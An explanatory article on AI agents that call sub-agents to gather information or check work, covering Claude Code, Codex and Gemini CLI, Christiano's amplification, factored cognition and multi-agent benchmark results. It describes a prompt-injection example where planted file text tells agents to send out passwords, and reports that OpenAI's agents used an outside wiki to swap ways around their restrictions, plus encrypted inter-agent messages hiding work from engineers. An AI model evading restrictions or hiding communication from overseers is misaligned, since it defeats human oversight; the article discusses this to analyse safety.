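# AI agents that call other agents to gather information or check their work, and when this is safer

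## What happens when one AI agent calls another?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It uses a tool such as a file search or a web browser, reads the result, picks its next step, and repeats this until the task is done. Many agents can also start other agents and give them part of the task. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, noted in March that most coding agents supported this.

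A model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it is called the harness, which Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines as the loop that calls the model, handles its requests for tools and decides when to stop. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and cost is usually measured in tokens. Its context window is the limit on how many tokens it can take into account at once, and everything an agent reads during a job takes up room there. Long before the window is full, useful facts can get buried under search results and error logs, a problem that OpenAI's *Subagents* calls "context pollution".

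The main agent is the agent responsible for the user's task. It can start a sub-agent, which has its own context window, instructions and permissions, to do one job. A checker judges finished work or a proposed action, and can be either a sub-agent or an ordinary program, such as a set of automatic tests.

### A fault in a payments program

Suppose a shop's payments program occasionally charges a customer twice for one purchase. An engineer describes the problem to a coding agent and asks for a fix. The steps in this imaginary case follow the documentation of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

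The main agent has only the complaint and whatever else the engineer has typed. It needs to find where, among several thousand files, the program charges a card. It could search the files itself, but each one it opened would add to its context, so it calls a sub-agent to search instead.

A model calls another agent by writing a request as part of its ordinary output. The request names a tool (in Claude Code the tool is simply "Agent"), the kind of sub-agent it wants, and a task message. The harness then starts a second loop with an empty conversation and adds the sub-agent's standing instructions, a few facts such as the working folder, and the task message. According to Anthropic, the sub-agent does not see the earlier conversation or the files that the main agent has already read. Most sub-agents do load the project's file of house rules. Explore, the built-in searcher, skips it to keep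 research fast and cheap, so the main agent has to include any house rule that matters to the search in the task message. A useful message here would ask the sub-agent to find every place where the program sends a charge and report what happens when the card company's reply is late, with file names and line numbers.

The Explore sub-agent can read and search files, but the harness doesn't give it the tools to write or edit them. Suppose it reads forty files, spends some time looking in the refunds code by mistake, and then finds that a double charge happens because the program sends the charge again when the card company takes more than thirty seconds to answer. It reports this in a final message, and its loop ends. The calling agent receives only that message, while the file contents and the mistaken search stay in the sub-agent's own transcript. This can save the calling agent a lot of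 context. In a customer-support example in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a sub-agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and passes on between 50 and 100.

Claude Code now gives the main agent the sub-agent's report under a header warning that any instructions or approvals in it come from the sub-agent and carry no authority from the user. In June 2025, the main agent's description of the tool included the line that a sub-agent's outputs "should generally be trusted". Willison found this line by intercepting the traffic of that earlier version.

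The main agent changes the two relevant files so that each payment carries a unique number and the card company can ignore a repeat. Then it sends the checker a task message listing the changed files and the requirement that each payment must produce exactly one charge, even when the reply is late. It also asks the checker to run every test and try some awkward cases of its own. The main agent leaves out why it chose this fix and what it rejected, because the checker only needs to determine whether the program meets the requirement.

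The checker should establish that from the program's behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may well report that it has booked the flight, when what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. Here the checker would count the charges in a test account. Suppose it restarts the program halfway through a payment, and the restarted program generates a new number and charges the card again. The checker then returns "failed" and reports the second charge.

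Depending on the design, the harness or the main agent decides what happens next. In Anthropic's sample code for this pattern, the harness accepts the work if the verdict is a pass. Otherwise, it adds the checker's findings to the requirements and has the coding agent try again, stopping with an error after three failed attempts. In an ordinary Claude Code session, the main agent receives the verdict as one more report and can act on it, dispute it or ignore it.

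### Gathering information and checking work

The harness handles both calls in the example the same way, but they serve different purposes. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) treats them as separate designs, "orchestrator-subagent" for delegating parts of a task and "generator-verifier" for checking an output, and a system can use either without the other.

A sub-agent that gathers information answers an open question, and later work relies on what it returns. Its answer can be wrong or incomplete. If the program also repeats charges in its subscriptions code and Explore never looked there, nothing in its report on the first cause would reveal the gap. A checker answers a closed question, and its verdict determines whether the work goes forward, so the risk is that it passes bad work or rejects good work. Anthropic reports that the most significant failure with checkers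 is passing work too early, after running one or two tests and seeing them succeed. Anthropic adds that a checker told only to see whether the output is good will approve almost anything.

How much to tell the sub-agent also depends on its purpose. A sub-agent that searches usually does better with more background. One that checks work needs the full requirements but perhaps not the history of the main conversation. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a sub-agent for review because it does not inherit that conversation's assumptions and blind spots.

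### What sets a sub-agent apart

An ordinary tool does what its code specifies. A search for the word "charge" returns every line that contains it, and repeating the search gives the same result unless the files change. A sub-agent can look like an ordinary tool to the agent that calls it, as Google's *Subagents* explains of Gemini CLI, the company's command-line coding agent. But a sub-agent uses a model to choose what to read, when to stop and what to leave out. That model can also obey instructions planted in the text it reads, which a word search cannot do.

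A sub-agent also differs from a model rereading its own answer. An agent that reviews its fix in the same conversation still has the reasoning behind that fix in its context. A checker starts with a fresh context, without that reasoning. Claude Code also offers forks, which are sub-agents that inherit the whole conversation so far. A fork suits a side task that needs a lot of background, but it is hardly an independent reviewer, because it inherits the earlier reasoning too.

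In a group of equal agents, no single agent is responsible for the whole task. The agents might read and write a shared store of findings, with no coordinator. Sub-agents, by contrast, work under a main agent. Anthropic distinguishes them from its experimental "agent teams" because sub-agents report only to their parent, while team members message one another. The distinction is now a little less clear, because Claude Code's current documentation describes sub-agents that can, with the right tool, message other named agents in the session.

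### The choices a designer makes

When one agent calls another, the first decision is what to pass on. The calling agent normally writes the task message itself, so how well the sub-agent understands the job depends on how good that message is. Designers can also control what material the sub-agent gets. *Building an internal agent* describes a system in which the calling agent picks both the prompt and the files that the sub-agent may open.

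In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a sub-agent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the setup guide for its coding agent Codex, includes sample files that assign different models to different sub-agents. The explorer uses a small, fast model at medium effort, with instructions to cite files and avoid proposing fixes unless asked. The reviewer uses a stronger model at high effort, with instructions to look for correctness errors, security flaws and missing tests. Both sub-agents have read-only access.

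Permissions need care because a sub-agent's settings don't always show what it can do. Google's sample security auditor has only two tools, for reading and searching files, and is instructed to report problems, not fix them. Anthropic's sample code reviewer has no editing tools, but according to the documentation it can still change files through Bash, the tool for running commands. The main agent's settings can also override those of the sub-agent. If the engineer has put Claude Code into the mode that skips permission prompts, its sub-agents run in that mode too, whatever their own files specify. Codex likewise reapplies the permission choices a user has made during the session, even when the sub-agent's file sets a different default.

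The main agent can decide when to call a sub-agent, based on a short description of each one. The user can also ask for one by name, or a rule in the project file can require a review of every change. Anthropic says that designs with several agents use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Calling more often is not always better. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several company deployments, a single agent with "skills", instructions that it loads when it needs them, frequently beat a design with sub-agents on quality. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured small average gains from sub-agents at up to 3.8 times the cost.

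The last choice is whether the main agent may ignore the result. An instruction to heed the checker is only text in the agent's context window, so the agent can ignore it. A hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed moment, is harder to bypass. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that runs the tests when the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if any fail. To prevent an endless loop, though, the hook lets the agent finish on its next try, even if the tests still fail.

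Defaults differ by product. The table is based on 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Codex column dates from mid-2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a sub-agent | Main agent or user | Main agent, only when the user asks | Main agent or user |
| Access, if the designer sets none | Most of the main agent's tools | The session's sandbox policy | All of the main session's tools |
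| Layers of sub-agents below the main agent | Three | One | One |
| Other limits | 20 running at once | 6 open at once | 30 turns and 10 minutes each |

### What "safer" and "more robust" mean

People who call these designs safer or more robust may have any of four things in mind. In the payments case they would be:

- Fewer wrong results. The double charge is really gone, and the fix has not broken refunds.
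- Fewer harmful actions. While they work, the agents do not delete customer records or charge real cards as a test.
- Less damage under attack. Someone has planted text in a file telling any agent that reads it to send out the shop's passwords (a prompt injection), and little or nothing comes of it.
- Easier human oversight. The engineer can see which agent did what, and why, and can step in.

A design can reduce one risk and increase another. A checker with Bash can restart the program and catch the second charge, so fewer wrong fixes get through, but it can also use Bash to do harm. Splitting access among sub-agents so that each has less may limit an attack, though *Building an internal agent* doubts that the security gain is meaningful.

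Calling another agent can make oversight easier or harder. When a sub-agent running in the background needs permission for something, Claude Code helps by showing the user the request and naming the sub-agent that made it. But if the engineer grants permission for the whole session, the grant covers every agent in the session, including the main one. In Codex, delegation has made some of the work harder to see. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026 the tool has encrypted a main agent's instructions to its sub-agents when it runs on certain models, including the two larger versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had given no reason. An engineer using one of those models could still read the finished fix, but the session history would show only an unreadable string in place of what the main agent asked the checker to check.

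## Why might calling other agents make an AI system safer?

The main safety arguments for these designs predate the agents that now use them and began as answers to a problem of supervision. People can correct an AI system only if they can tell when its work is bad, and this gets harder as the work becomes longer and more technical. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a solution in which whoever is judging the work could consult many copies of a model.

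### One judge, many copies

A person can use a weak model to answer a question that is too hard for the model alone. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, which the model can't answer. So the person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The model can answer all three questions, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

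Christiano then replaced the person with a "leader" agent, which can start other agents, question them and read their replies before it acts. In a further version, those agents can start agents of their own. This closely resembles a main agent calling sub-agents, but Christiano's purpose was different. He wanted a way to say what a highly capable system ought to do without writing down everything people value. If people could trust each small answer and the method for combining them, perhaps they could trust the stronger system too.

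### Making a rare failure rarer

Delegation by itself makes a system less reliable. If a job depends on ten answers and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Christiano called the problem of recovering the lost reliability "reliability amplification", and later in 2016 he suggested a solution in which three agents discuss the question and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins.

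Suppose three agents vote on an answer, and each goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. When only one goes wrong, the other two can outvote it. The chance that at least two go wrong is 3ε² − 2ε³. If ε is 1%, that is about 0.03%, or one failure in 3,400 instead of one in 100.

This works only if the good agents can recognise a good proposal. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks at random. If the agents can't tell which answer is bad, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%. The agents also need roughly equal ability, because a bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two could persuade them to accept its proposal. In a long task, the agents have to work out a plan they all understand, because if only one understands it and that agent later fails, the others can't take over.

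Readers of the proposal saw a bigger problem, which is that voting can make failures more likely. It helps when failures are rare and scattered, but if each copy gets a question wrong 90% of the time and the wrong copies all give the same answer, the same formula gives a failure rate of 97%. Identical copies may also fail together on the same misleading input, in which case three votes are little more reliable than one.

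Christiano replied that voting deals only with random failures. For inputs that reliably cause failure, he proposed "security amplification", which aims to make such inputs harder for an attacker to find. No agent would read the whole input. He imagined an agent that breaks down whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". If separate agents each read one word, and the others handle only abstract descriptions of what those agents found, perhaps no agent ever sees the phrase. The attacker would then have to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves.

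He presented this as plausible but untested, and later added a note that the method could not work on its own. It also makes an attack harder for an agent to notice, because the agent may see only a fragment of it.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It repeats three steps:

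1. A person, H, takes a question and splits it into subquestions. Copies of the model, X, answer them, and H combines the answers. The paper writes this combined system as Amplify^H(X).
2. The researchers train X to give the combined system's final answer directly, without the subquestions.
3. H starts again with the improved X as a helper.

At first X answers at random, so H does all the work. X then learns to copy H's simplest answers, and H can use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions. X learns to answer those in turn.

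The paper tests this on five toy problems. In one of them, the model receives a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another, and must find where a given number ends up after the rule is applied many times. To apply the rule 40 times, the system finds where the number lands after 20, then finds where that result lands after 20 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The method consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

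So the training loop can work when nobody supplies the answers. But H in these experiments was a short hand-written program, and the tasks were designed to split neatly. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. The method depends on what they call its key assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. They thought this condition was fairly easy to meet, because the model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one, and copies trained only to solve the problem they are given should avoid the internal politics of a human team.

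A coding agent that calls sub-agents carries out the first step of this loop, usually with no training afterwards. It also uses a model in place of the human, H, in Christiano and colleagues' scheme. H's choices about how to split a question and weigh the answers were supposed to bring human preferences into the system. When the main agent makes those choices instead, the safety argument needs another reason to trust them.

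### Can hard questions be split?

The research organisation Ought spent several years working on the assumption behind this approach, that a group of workers who don't know the big picture could answer very hard questions if each did small, mostly independent tasks. Breaking thinking up this way is called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

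Christiano had already described a case where it might not. Suppose a group of workers must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each worker has only one day and has never seen calculus. Perhaps nobody can learn the theory in a day. The group would then have to understand the theory without any single member understanding it, and the members would still have to write correct sentences about it. Christiano called this a hard problem and left it open.

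Ought tested milder versions with people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each player was new to the problem and inherited the notes and code of the previous players. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay teams started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug was still there at the end, probably because nobody could both understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes.

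This is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players were new to the format, few worked on each puzzle, and the experiment lacked a proper comparison with people working alone. They also worked in sequence on one shared document, whereas the hypothesis calls for separate subquestions. The finding about handoffs may be more useful. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read, and making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

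Ought (2020) came closer to testing the hypothesis. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, either clearly true or clearly false, then argued for it with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

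At the best setting, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. However, Ought picked that setting after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed so much that other settings did far worse. At a more ordinary setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims. Ought also couldn't tell whether splitting an argument into subclaims had worked better than showing the judges some quotations, which is the comparison that bears most directly on factored cognition.

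Models soon did the same kind of work. In early tests by the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3 could not solve some arithmetic problems directly but could solve them when they were split into smaller problems. Arithmetic is almost the easiest thing to split, however, so these tests are weak evidence about questions like the one about the textbook.

### Harm that no single part reveals

The film reviews also produced small examples of a problem that worried critics of amplification. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they look convincing, but the reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The argument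 was missing evidence, and nobody could show that gap by quoting the review. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had failed to catch, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence of this sort.

If a false conclusion can get past people who check one step at a time, a harmful plan might too. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) argued more broadly against building trustworthy systems out of nearly trustworthy parts. He said that training a model to behave in some way produces a model that mostly behaves that way but has odd deviations, and that nobody had shown that a large structure of such models would keep the deviations in check. He also complained that each of Christiano's answers seemed to solve one problem by making another worse, so he could see no single set-up in which the whole scheme worked.

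Christiano replied that he was not arguing that aligned parts, meaning parts that try to do what people want, necessarily make an aligned system, just as aligned neurons would not necessarily make an aligned brain. If aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned system, its safety has to come from how the parts work together, which the early experiments hardly tested. Christiano was open about his uncertainty, and in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

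### Finding a flaw and avoiding one

The argument for checkers is simpler and doesn't depend on having a tree of workers. Pointing out a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. In some logic puzzles, the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition on a long list holds. This can be very hard, but a checker can show that a proposed answer fails by naming one condition it breaks.

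In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether this also holds for ordinary text. They trained one model both to summarise passages and to criticise summaries, so the critic had no knowledge that the writer lacked. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when shown eight of the model's criticisms than when working unaided.

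Assisted readers might have listed more flaws only because they were persuaded of some that weren't there. To check, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Unaided readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time and assisted readers 45%. The share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (73% unaided, 71% assisted). So the assistance did help readers find real flaws, though they still missed more than half of the planted ones. The study also found signs that the models could sometimes detect that an answer was bad without stating why, and larger models showed no clear improvement in this. When a checker names no problem, that is therefore not good evidence that it detected none.

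In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code instead of summaries. OpenAI was training ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, but the raters were missing errors. The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so that critiques could be scored against known bugs. They also asked the contractors to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. People then rated other critiques of the same code, and the team trained a model, CriticGPT, to write the kind they rated highly.

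CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Reviewers who worked from its critiques, often deleting some of its comments, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones.

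The researchers also ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. A second rater who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique did so in 6% of cases. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The code samples were also all short, and McAleese and colleagues warned that they had not tested the critic on work across several files, which is most of what coding agents now do.

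In later work, *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without human ratings, rewarding it when another model used its feedback to produce a better program. On hard programming tests, repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised success rates by up to 106% in relative terms, and the critic also helped models stronger than the one it had trained with. This setup is much closer to how a checker works inside a coding agent, but it lacks the human reader who threw out the imaginary bugs in the CriticGPT study.

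### Five claims and what they assume

The case for calling other agents comes down to five separate claims. A design can satisfy one and fail another.

- The system can use more relevant information. Sub-agents can read far more than fits in one context window, so the main agent decides on the basis of more evidence. This assumes that the question divides sensibly and that the facts that matter survive into the reports. In Ought's film experiment, a review mocked a group of activists as "kids" and "brats". Read on their own, those quotations suggested high-school students, while the evidence that they were adults lay scattered through the review.
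- Someone independent checks the work. This assumes that the checker can recognise an error when it sees one, and that it doesn't tend to make the same errors as the author. If both run on the same model, a fresh context does nothing about gaps in what that model knows.
- Each agent can have narrower permissions. Computer security has long followed the rule of least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access that its own job needs. An agent that reads web pages then has no way to delete files. The assumption here is that the agent with the power to delete files won't simply do what the web reader's report tells it to.
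- People can inspect the messages. A single model's reasoning may be hard to follow, but a system that splits its work has to write down its requests and replies. Ought contrasts systems whose individual steps people can supervise with systems that people judge only by their results. The claim assumes that the messages are honest, that somebody reads them, and that the agents have no other channel. The last of these can fail in practice: Import AI (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an outside wiki to pool answers and swap ways around their restrictions.
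- Smaller tasks are easier to judge. A reviewer can check one function more reliably than a whole payments program. This assumes that if every part passes, the whole is acceptable. Suppose one sub-agent copies customer records into a folder of test data, and another publishes the test data so that outside developers can use it. Each has done a reasonable job by its own instructions, and the shop has just leaked its customers' details.

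## When do several agents gather information better than one?

Suppose someone wants the names of everyone on the boards of seventy companies. An agent working alone has to open the companies' pages one after another, and each page stays in its context window. A main agent can instead divide the companies among sub-agents, which work at the same time. Each sub-agent reads its share of the pages in its own context window and returns a short list of names. If ten sub-agents read 50,000 tokens each and return 500 each, the main agent reads 5,000 tokens instead of 500,000.

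Willison considers this saving the main value of sub-agents. He says the main agent could debug or review its own work perfectly well if it had the tokens to spare. If he is right, delegating the reading helps mainly when doing it all in one context window would cause serious problems.

### Why long contexts cause trouble

Before a model writes each token, parts of it called attention heads give a weight to every token already in the context window, and the weights in each head add up to 1. As the window fills, that fixed total is divided among more tokens, which can leave less for an important fact. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) attributes "context rot", the tendency of models to make worse decisions as their context grows, to this limited attention. Yan works at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin.

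Models also make poorer use of a fact in the middle of a long text than of one near the start or end. Tran and Kiela (2026) cite this "lost in the middle" effect in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, along with evidence that length alone hurts performance, even when the model has retrieved everything it needs.

Long contexts are also slow and expensive. The model processes the whole conversation each time it picks a next step, so every file and abandoned idea keeps adding to the cost of a session, as Anthropic warns.

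### Keeping the text outside the window

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to the user's own text. In its design, software around an ordinary model stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment, so the model's context window never has to hold the whole text at once. The model writes short programs to look at parts of the text. It can also call a function that sends a piece of text and a question to a new call of the model and stores the reply in another variable. The main model keeps writing programs and reading their output until it can answer.

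Suppose the text contains 400 contracts and the user asks how many promise a refund within 14 days. The main model can answer without reading the contracts itself. It can write a program that splits the text wherever a new contract begins, sends each contract to another agent with the same yes-or-no question, and counts the yeses.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) includes the instructions given to the model in one such system. According to them, the model can send a list of questions at once, and the environment cuts off printed output beyond about 20,000 characters, so the model can't print the entire text into its own window. The same model handles both the main task and the calls, and there is only one layer of calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a version in which calls can make further calls. The model opens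 a separate working text for a subproblem, sees only that text while it works, and passes only the answer back.

A coding agent's sub-agent chooses which files to open and can miss one. Here, an ordinary loop makes a separate call for each contract, so the system examines every contract if the program is correct. The model can still misread a contract during any of these calls.

### Anthropic's research system

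Much of the case for using several agents to gather information rests on figures from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. The main agent in this system plans its research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five sub-agents at once. Each one searches the web, judges the results, searches again and reports back. The main agent reads the reports and decides whether to start more sub-agents. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

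On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the main agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them, but the single agent failed after a slow series of searches.

Anthropic's multi-agent systems also typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times). Anthropic thinks this greater token use is the main reason such systems work. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. These are correlations, and they come from a different test than the 90.2% figure, but they raise the question of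 how much of the gain would remain if the single agent could use as many tokens as the team.

A single agent can't always use a larger token budget, though, because it reads one thing at a time and its context window fills up. Anthropic argues that separate context windows let the system use more tokens. Running sub-agents and tools in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the main agent had to wait for each batch of sub-agents to finish, so one slow search could delay everything.

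Dividing the work well was hard. When the main agent gave brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic's engineers therefore instructed the main agent to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. They also thought the design was a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work, which they said included most coding.

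### One agent that writes

Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, published one day before Anthropic's post, that such systems were fragile. He imagined a main agent that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one sub-agent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that can go up and down. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the main agent has to combine the two.

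Copying the full task to both sub-agents reduces the misunderstanding, but their pictures may still clash in style because neither can see what the other is doing. Every action involves small, unwritten decisions, and Yan argued that agents working apart will make them differently. He recommended using one continuous agent, with a second model to compress its history if a job ran too long.

Yan did see a use for sub-agents that only answer questions, as those in Claude Code mostly did at the time, because their searches stay out of the main agent's history. So he and Anthropic disagreed less than his title suggests. Agents can read the same file without interfering with each other, but they can undo each other's work if they edit it. Agents that only read can still return conflicting answers, but the main agent has a chance to compare them before anything changes.

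In April 2026 Yan revised his advice. Cognition now had multi-agent systems that worked, and in most of them "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes and the others contribute information or advice (the single-writer design). In one of Cognition's versions, a code reviewer starts with a fresh context, and in another, a weaker model can consult a stronger one. Yan still thought read-only search agents were more like tool calls than real collaboration.

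He also described a Devin that manages other Devins on large projects. This only partly fits the idea of a single writer, since the managed agents also write code. It took a lot of work to get right, because the managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little information about, and agents acted as if the agents under them had the same information they did. In public demonstrations, large groups of agents have built a web browser or a compiler. Yan called these demonstrations exciting but pointed out that those projects have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

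By October 2026 Anthropic was advising companies to fold many of their sub-agents back into the main agent, particularly planners, routers that pass each request to a specialist, and specialists for one area of the business. Companies had often given each team its own sub-agent, so the system copied the organisation chart. One company's customer-facing agent had a dozen specialists, which slowed the replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

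KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report on Anthropic's advice against using too many subagents, gives as one reason that each handoff is a summary, and summaries lose detail. It adds that one customer, which Anthropic did not name, measured roughly double the speed with a single agent. Parallel reading had made Anthropic's research system faster, but a customer-service request may involve little that agents can read in parallel. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's design for shopping agents, uses the example of a customer returning an item. The request may involve the order history, the current basket and the product catalogue together, so separate specialist agents would each have to fetch the same data or keep passing the job back and forth.

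Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when a crowded context measurably harms a single agent's work, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterward, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. Broad research usually meets at least the second condition. But all of this advice comes from companies' experience with their own products and customers, and much of it isn't supported by published measurements.

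### A controlled comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave every design the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They compared five:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised system, a main agent divides the work among sub-agents and combines what they return.
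- In a decentralised system, the agents all read one another's answers and debate.
- A hybrid adds direct messages between sub-agents to the centralised design.

They tried these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four tests, and with eight of them on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and the centralised system. Its last two columns show each design's change relative to the single agent.

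| Test | Single agent | Centralised | Centralised, change | Independent, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
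| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The average change across all the tests and team designs was −0.3%, but the results varied enormously. Kim and colleagues looked at records of the agents' work to see why. To judge a merger, one sub-agent could read the news and regulatory announcements, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The main agent then had three useful reports to combine, whereas a single agent went through the same sources in sequence and didn't get far enough into any of them. Making a stone wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. The teams gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory.

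The web research test is the closest to Anthropic's system, but the centralised design gained almost nothing on it. Debating agents did somewhat better, at +9.2%. One likely reason the centralised design gained so little is that Kim and colleagues held reasoning to an average of 4,800 tokens per task, however many agents shared them, so a team couldn't do better by using more tokens. With so few tokens, a single agent was probably also less likely to overfill its context window, the problem sub-agents are supposed to prevent. In a further experiment on the same test, strong sub-agents under a weak main agent did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one, whereas Anthropic's system had put the stronger model in charge.

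Teams also used more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Turns rose faster than the number of agents, and beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget left too little for each one to reason well.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to the 260 results to predict how well a design would perform. In the equation, adding agents has a small positive effect of 0.040, which shrinks by 0.236 for each standard deviation that the single agent's success rate is above average. The effect therefore reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which is a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the equation predicts that adding agents makes performance worse. This makes sense because an agent that already solves most tasks has little left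 to gain, while a team still has to spend effort on coordination.

The 45% figure is less certain than the general pattern. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie well to either side of 45%. The shrinking effect was also no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for having results from only six tests. Two results break the rule. On Terminal-Bench, a main agent with sub-agents did worse than a single agent, even though the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. On WorkBench, debating agents gained 5.6% over a single agent that was already at 63%.

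The equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting. A much simpler version, using only the models' general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The equation did pick the best design for 87% of the held-back configurations, but these came from the same six tests, and predicting success rates on an entirely new test was much harder. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also date from 2025. If the pattern holds, stronger models should gain less from working with other agents on the same tests, and the case for using sub-agents would depend on harder ones.

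### Seventeen times the errors?

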